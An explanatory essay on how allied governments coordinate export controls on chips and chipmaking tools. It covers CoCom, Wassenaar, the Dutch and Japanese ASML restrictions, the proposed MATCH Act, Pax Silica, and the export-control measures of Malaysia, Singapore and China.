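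### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no founding treaty, but each member had the unusual power to veto any exception that would let another member sell a listed item to a Communist country.

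This veto worked only if exporters described their goods honestly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large machine tools that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controllers. The sellers told Japanese officials that they were exporting a simpler machine that didn't need CoCom's approval. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it in 1985, after the machines had arrived.

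Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and barred it from exporting to Communist countries for a year. In 1988 Congress added a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company. Japan also increased its penalties and hired more people to review exports, so American pressure improved an ally's enforcement.

The harm is harder to measure. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, although American officials blamed the machines for the change. Norwegian police also found that companies in other CoCom countries, including France, had sold the Soviet Union similar tools, so punishing two companies did not show that the rest of the alliance had kept its promises.

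### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members can change its control lists only by consensus.

Members change the control lists by consensus, so any member can veto a change. Unlike under CoCom, they cannot veto each other's exports. If Japan refuses to let a laboratory buy a listed machine, Italy can still approve the sale of one. For the more sensitive dual-use items, Italy would have to notify the other members if it approved essentially the same sale that another member had refused in the previous three years, but it would not have to cancel the sale.

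Russia can use that second veto to stop the lists from covering technology that its own armed forces want to buy. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, other members have increasingly adopted matching controls outside the Arrangement. In 2024 the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and several EU countries did this for quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking technology. BIS created a license exception for countries with equivalent controls, which gave other countries a commercial reason to adopt them. The EU added many of the same items to its common list in 2025.

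Small groups can move quickly because they leave out the governments most likely to object. But a supplier outside the group can still sell, so small groups work best when only a few countries make what the buyer needs. This is nearly true of advanced chipmaking equipment, most of which comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict chipmaking machines

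ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose short wavelength lets them print extremely fine patterns. Around 2019, a Chinese customer was waiting for one. The United States couldn't block the sale directly because the machine contained too little American content for US rules to apply. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The Dutch license lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

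Under the American export controls of October 2022, American toolmakers lost business in China, while Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling there. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding, which they did not publish. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. These machines use a longer wavelength of light than EUV machines and project the pattern through a thin layer of water. Chipmakers can make finer patterns with them by exposing each layer several times.

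Neither government named China as the target. In her letter to parliament, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave three national reasons: keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. These reasons are plausible, since the Netherlands has an interest in protecting ASML, but they also applied before the American requests, so they don't explain the timing well.

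BIS applied more direct pressure in October 2023 by claiming authority over exports of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories, even if the machines contained very little American technology. In September 2024 the Dutch government began licensing both models itself, and ASML told shareholders that it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington. This is at least as good an example of pressure as of successful negotiation, because the Dutch regained authority over their own exports by adopting a control that Washington wanted. Amuse on X, however, treats it as proof that negotiation works.

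Large gaps remained in the controls. Chinese buyers rushed to order DUV machines, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). By one estimate, China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. SMIC uses some of them to make AI processors for Huawei, although industry insiders believe that only about 40 percent of the chips work, compared with the usual 80 percent.

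### The MATCH Act

Many members of Congress now want to close these gaps by law. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allies a deadline to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to impose restrictions on their companies' equipment.

The Senate version sets a 150-day deadline, which could be extended by up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If it became law on December 31, 2026, the deadline would be May 30, 2027, or August 28 with the full extension. Before acting against an ally, officials would have to find that they had exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm American security. According to Amuse on X, the House version sets a 240-day deadline and doesn't let officials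 use a waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice.

Both versions would go well beyond the current Dutch controls. The Senate text covers all DUV immersion machines and would require licenses for repairs, software updates and other services at designated Chinese factories. Commerce would normally deny these licenses. Since chipmakers depend on regular maintenance, the denials could reduce output from machines that China bought legally years ago, which a ban on new sales can't do.

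The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. It was probably one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to add to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill for months. It called the bill's reach over foreign companies unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 26, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that if the bill passed, his government would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The next day, ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking their government to get the European Commission to reject the bill publicly (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*). Xinhua is a Chinese state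 news agency and has an interest in publicizing disagreements among American allies, but Stan independently describes the same dispute.

The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should discuss and agree on export controls, not impose them on each other. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, citing Politico, reports that he privately asked EU ministers to be discreet to avoid a backlash in Washington. When European officials complained to the White House, officials there replied that the bill was Congress's idea. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor, said he wouldn't amend it to protect European industry.

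#### Would it work?

Supporters of a common rule have a good argument. China can still buy many of the machines it uses to make AI chips, and a common rule would stop toolmakers from winning sales that stricter governments forbid their competitors to make. A deadline also makes it harder for an ally to negotiate indefinitely while its companies keep selling.

Opponents warn that a wider ban would help Chinese toolmakers. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that it would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for chipmaking tools rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Because that growth began under the existing controls, it shows that restrictions encourage substitutes and that China was building them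 anyway.

An outright ban on most DUV tools would also affect far more than AI. China uses the same kind of machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which are common in cars and household electronics. The ban would therefore block a lot of ordinary trade to prevent a smaller amount of AI-chip production.

European politicians also object to a double standard. The Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis complained that Washington wants to block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips to China, according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). American officials could reply that an H200 chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a lithography machine can produce chips for years. That difference is real, but a Dutch company would also lose many of the sales Washington forbids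 while American companies kept the ones it allows.

### Newer arrangements and what their members owe

Other recent arrangements ask much less of their participants than the MATCH Act would.

The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative is the arrangement most clearly based on shared values. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced it at the Summit for Democracy in December 2021. By March 2023, 25 governments had endorsed its voluntary code of conduct, promising to consider human rights when reviewing exports that a buyer could misuse for surveillance or repression. The code doesn't require a government to refuse any particular sale. Bulgaria, whose surveillance export licenses Human Rights Watch criticized, also endorsed the code, though it probably issued many of those licenses before the code existed.

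President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centers, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can provide financing and diplomatic help for the packages it chooses. The order's stated aims are American leadership and less foreign dependence on rivals' technology. The program has no member governments, and its exports must still follow ordinary license rules.

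Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, covers the whole AI supply chain from minerals to data centers. Its first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* listed Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, as only a guest.

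The declaration's wording is mild, and it provides for no court, inspections or penalties. *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the full text, in which signatories "encourage efforts" to cooperate and "understand the importance" of enforcing their respective policies on sensitive technology. They commit to trust, fair markets and shared interests, but do not mention democracy or human rights.

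On November 15, 2026, ten participants went slightly further in the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces their definitions of the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure they want to protect, and their plans for five working groups. Shared definitions could make later controls easier to align, but the signatories did not agree to adopt any controls.

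| Arrangement | Participants | What they agree to | Stated values | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative | 25 governments in 2023 | Consider human rights in export decisions | Human rights | No |
| American AI Exports Program | US-led groups of companies and their foreign buyers | Terms of each sale | American leadership | Through contracts and export law |
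| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 signatories in August 2026 | Cooperate on supply chains and investment security | Trust, fair markets and prosperity | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 Pax Silica participants | Protect sensitive technology and set up working groups | Sovereignty, security and prosperity | No |

Only five of the ten governments that signed in San Francisco had endorsed the human-rights code by March 2023: Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other five (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) include major buyers, investors and trading hubs, so the United States would gain little from a supply-chain group limited to the code's endorsers.

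Countries also join for commercial reasons. When Paraguay signed the Pax Silica Declaration in October 2026, its president promised investment and jobs, and the American company Crusoe Energy had just agreed to build a data center there with a local partner, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026). Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* explains that signatories will also get "concierge" help with buying American AI products through the exports program. It adds that non-American companies appeared ineligible to join the groups making the offers, which makes the program less attractive to countries that want to sell technology as well as buy it.

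### Malaysia and Singapore respond

Countries that host data centers or handle shipments have less reason than the United States to stop the diversion of chips. Their customs services do the extra work and their companies may lose business, while most of the security benefit goes to the United States. These countries may still try to stop diversion to keep their own access to chips or to protect their reputation.

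In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, which gives officials time to question a shipment before it leaves. But the rule works only if companies declare the chips correctly, and it doesn't cover a Chinese customer that rents chips inside Malaysia.

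In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centers would also have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two figures could expose missing chips. Using the earlier estimate of 125 megawatts for 100,000 H200s, a data center with 8,000 of them would draw about 10 megawatts at full load. If its meter never showed more than 4 megawatts, officials would have good reason to ask where the other chips were. The operator might answer that it had few customers, so officials could use the records to decide where to look but not to prove diversion.

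Singapore relies on its own list of controlled goods, United Nations sanctions and fraud law. The fraud charged in the 2025 server case carries up to 20 years in prison, and police can search offices and seize records. The weakness of relying on fraud law is that a company may break American rules without deceiving anyone in Singapore, for example when the seller knows where the servers are going.

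Singapore and Malaysia's efforts didn't keep either country off the American list. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration as an "aligned partner," BIS released the rule that requires licenses for advanced chips going to both countries. BIS may have had evidence that their existing measures weren't working, but the rule weakened the incentive for other governments to copy those measures.

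### The threat against countries that tolerate evasion

In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider punishing them. The possible penalties it listed were import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

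"Tolerate" could describe a government that protects smugglers, or one that has too few customs officers to catch them. The threat of import restrictions can change the first government's policy, but the second needs training and money. The restrictions would also affect exporters with no connection to chips. A Malaysian furniture maker, for example, could lose American customers because a data center operator lied about its tenants. That might create strong domestic pressure for enforcement, but it could also make the government less willing to share evidence of its own failures.

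#### Israeli chip designers

The rule has also disrupted companies in Israel, which Washington treats as a close partner. Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, and its AI chief, Erez Askal, praised "deep alliances," according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. A new American restriction on chip design took effect four days later.

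Suppose an Israeli startup designs a chip for car cameras and has it made in Taiwan. The foundry must generally presume that the chip is an advanced AI chip if it has enough transistors and is made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one. The foundry doesn't have to presume this if the chip's designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has accepted it individually, and certifies that the chip isn't one. An "authorized" designer can overcome the presumption in another way, but must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, and Israel is in neither group. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that don't already have approved status.

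BIS also removed other ways of rebutting the presumption for designers from countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Israel, which is in D:4. The foundry could still apply for a license, but this might delay the startup by months. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reportedly paused several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked the new requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC had not confirmed this.

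BIS has a reason to be strict about chip designers, because a Chinese company could use a foreign front to order chips from TSMC. But Israeli buyers can import even the most powerful finished AI chips without a license, so it is odd for BIS to presume that Israeli car-camera chips are a danger. The most likely explanation is that BIS reused old country groups without giving Israeli designers the exemption that Israeli buyers have.

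### Why recipients distrust exporters

American officials ask whether a recipient will keep its promises, and recipients have to ask the same about the United States. They can spend billions on a data center, and Washington may then change the rule that lets them buy more chips for it.

The AI Diffusion Rule made this fear widespread by setting caps for most countries. Shilov reports in *New export regs may see Israel requiring a license* that a market source in Israel called the limits "a major blow" and expected delays to research and data centers. Israeli companies could have faced limits on buying Nvidia products that Israelis had helped design. According to the Atlantic Council, other partners objected to the idea that the United States should keep them at least a generation behind the most advanced systems.

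The rule also divided the EU, putting ten members in the favored group and 17 in the middle one. The European Commission protested that selling chips to all EU members was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split was awkward because the EU is a single market, where a company can move a server from Germany to Poland as easily as within Germany. For the same reason, an American official might worry about whichever member has the weakest customs service.

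Allied protests may have helped end the rule, but American companies also wanted to sell more chips, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

European governments are also trying to depend less on American suppliers. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) links the EU's decision to sign the Pax Silica Declaration to "tech sovereignty" and to a new law meant to strengthen Europe's chip supply. Joining an American-led group can be consistent with building alternatives to American technology, because a buyer with alternatives has less to fear from a cutoff. But Europe will need many years to replace Nvidia's chips, if it can.

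Recipients worry about access to models as well as chips. At a Pax Silica event in June 2026, reporters asked about American restrictions on models from the AI company Anthropic. A State Department representative replied that American dominance and protecting critical technology were "not mutually exclusive," according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica for the State Department, said a careful release could protect partners from cyberattacks, but neither statement included a promise of access.

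### China's conditions on rare earths

China has shown that other exporters can use the same methods. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese license if they contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025) calls these rules highly similar to the American rules on foreign-made goods.

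The Chinese threshold was much lower, however. A foreign-made item could need a license if listed Chinese materials made up 0.1 percent of its value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25 percent for American parts. The ministry planned to refuse licenses for foreign military users and review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case.

China suspended these rules in November 2025 as part of the trade truce with the United States, but it kept earlier controls on seven rare earths. Companies applying under those controls had to explain who would use the materials and for what. Some complained to the Financial Times in June 2025 that Chinese officials were demanding sensitive business information. An Emirati or Chinese company faces the same problem when an American supplier asks for its customer list. The exporting government may need the information to prevent misuse, but can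 also use it to learn about a competitor or find out where a cutoff would hurt most.

China's rules also weaken an American argument for extraterritorial controls. If Washington can regulate a Dutch machine because it contains American technology, American officials will find it harder to explain why Beijing can't regulate the same machine because it contains Chinese magnets. They can argue that their purpose is better or their threshold more reasonable, but ASML would still have to satisfy both governments, and each could order it not to supply the other's customers.

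### Values, interests or pressure?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and other partners quickly adopted controls similar to American ones. The United States exempted goods from countries that did so from its new extraterritorial rules on Russia, much as it later did with chipmaking equipment. Europe moved much more slowly on China, though its governments had the same values and faced a similar American threat. The main difference was that Russia was attacking a neighboring country. The Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that Russia, not China, is Europe's main security problem.

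Shared interests therefore seem to explain the speed of cooperation between governments better than shared values do. European companies sold far less chip equipment to Russia than to China, so restricting sales to Russia cost them less. Values may also have played a part, since many Europeans objected to the invasion on principle.

American pressure explains more of the Dutch case. The Netherlands acted after American requests in 2019 and 2023, and again in 2024 after Washington claimed authority over two of ASML's models. It had its own reasons for each decision, but it has refused to accept the MATCH Act's terms voluntarily. Japan is harder to judge, because it adopted broad controls in 2023 with less public argument and has more reason than the Netherlands to worry about China's armed forces. A government that gives in to a threat has good reason to describe the decision as its own, so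 official statements are weak evidence either way.

A government's reason for cooperating affects how long its cooperation lasts. A government that fears a Chinese military buildup will inspect its own exporters without American pressure. If it fears only American penalties, it has reason to do the minimum, and its companies have reason to replace the American parts that bring their products under American law. ASML can't easily do this because it makes important light sources in San Diego, but a company designing a new machine could use other suppliers from the start.
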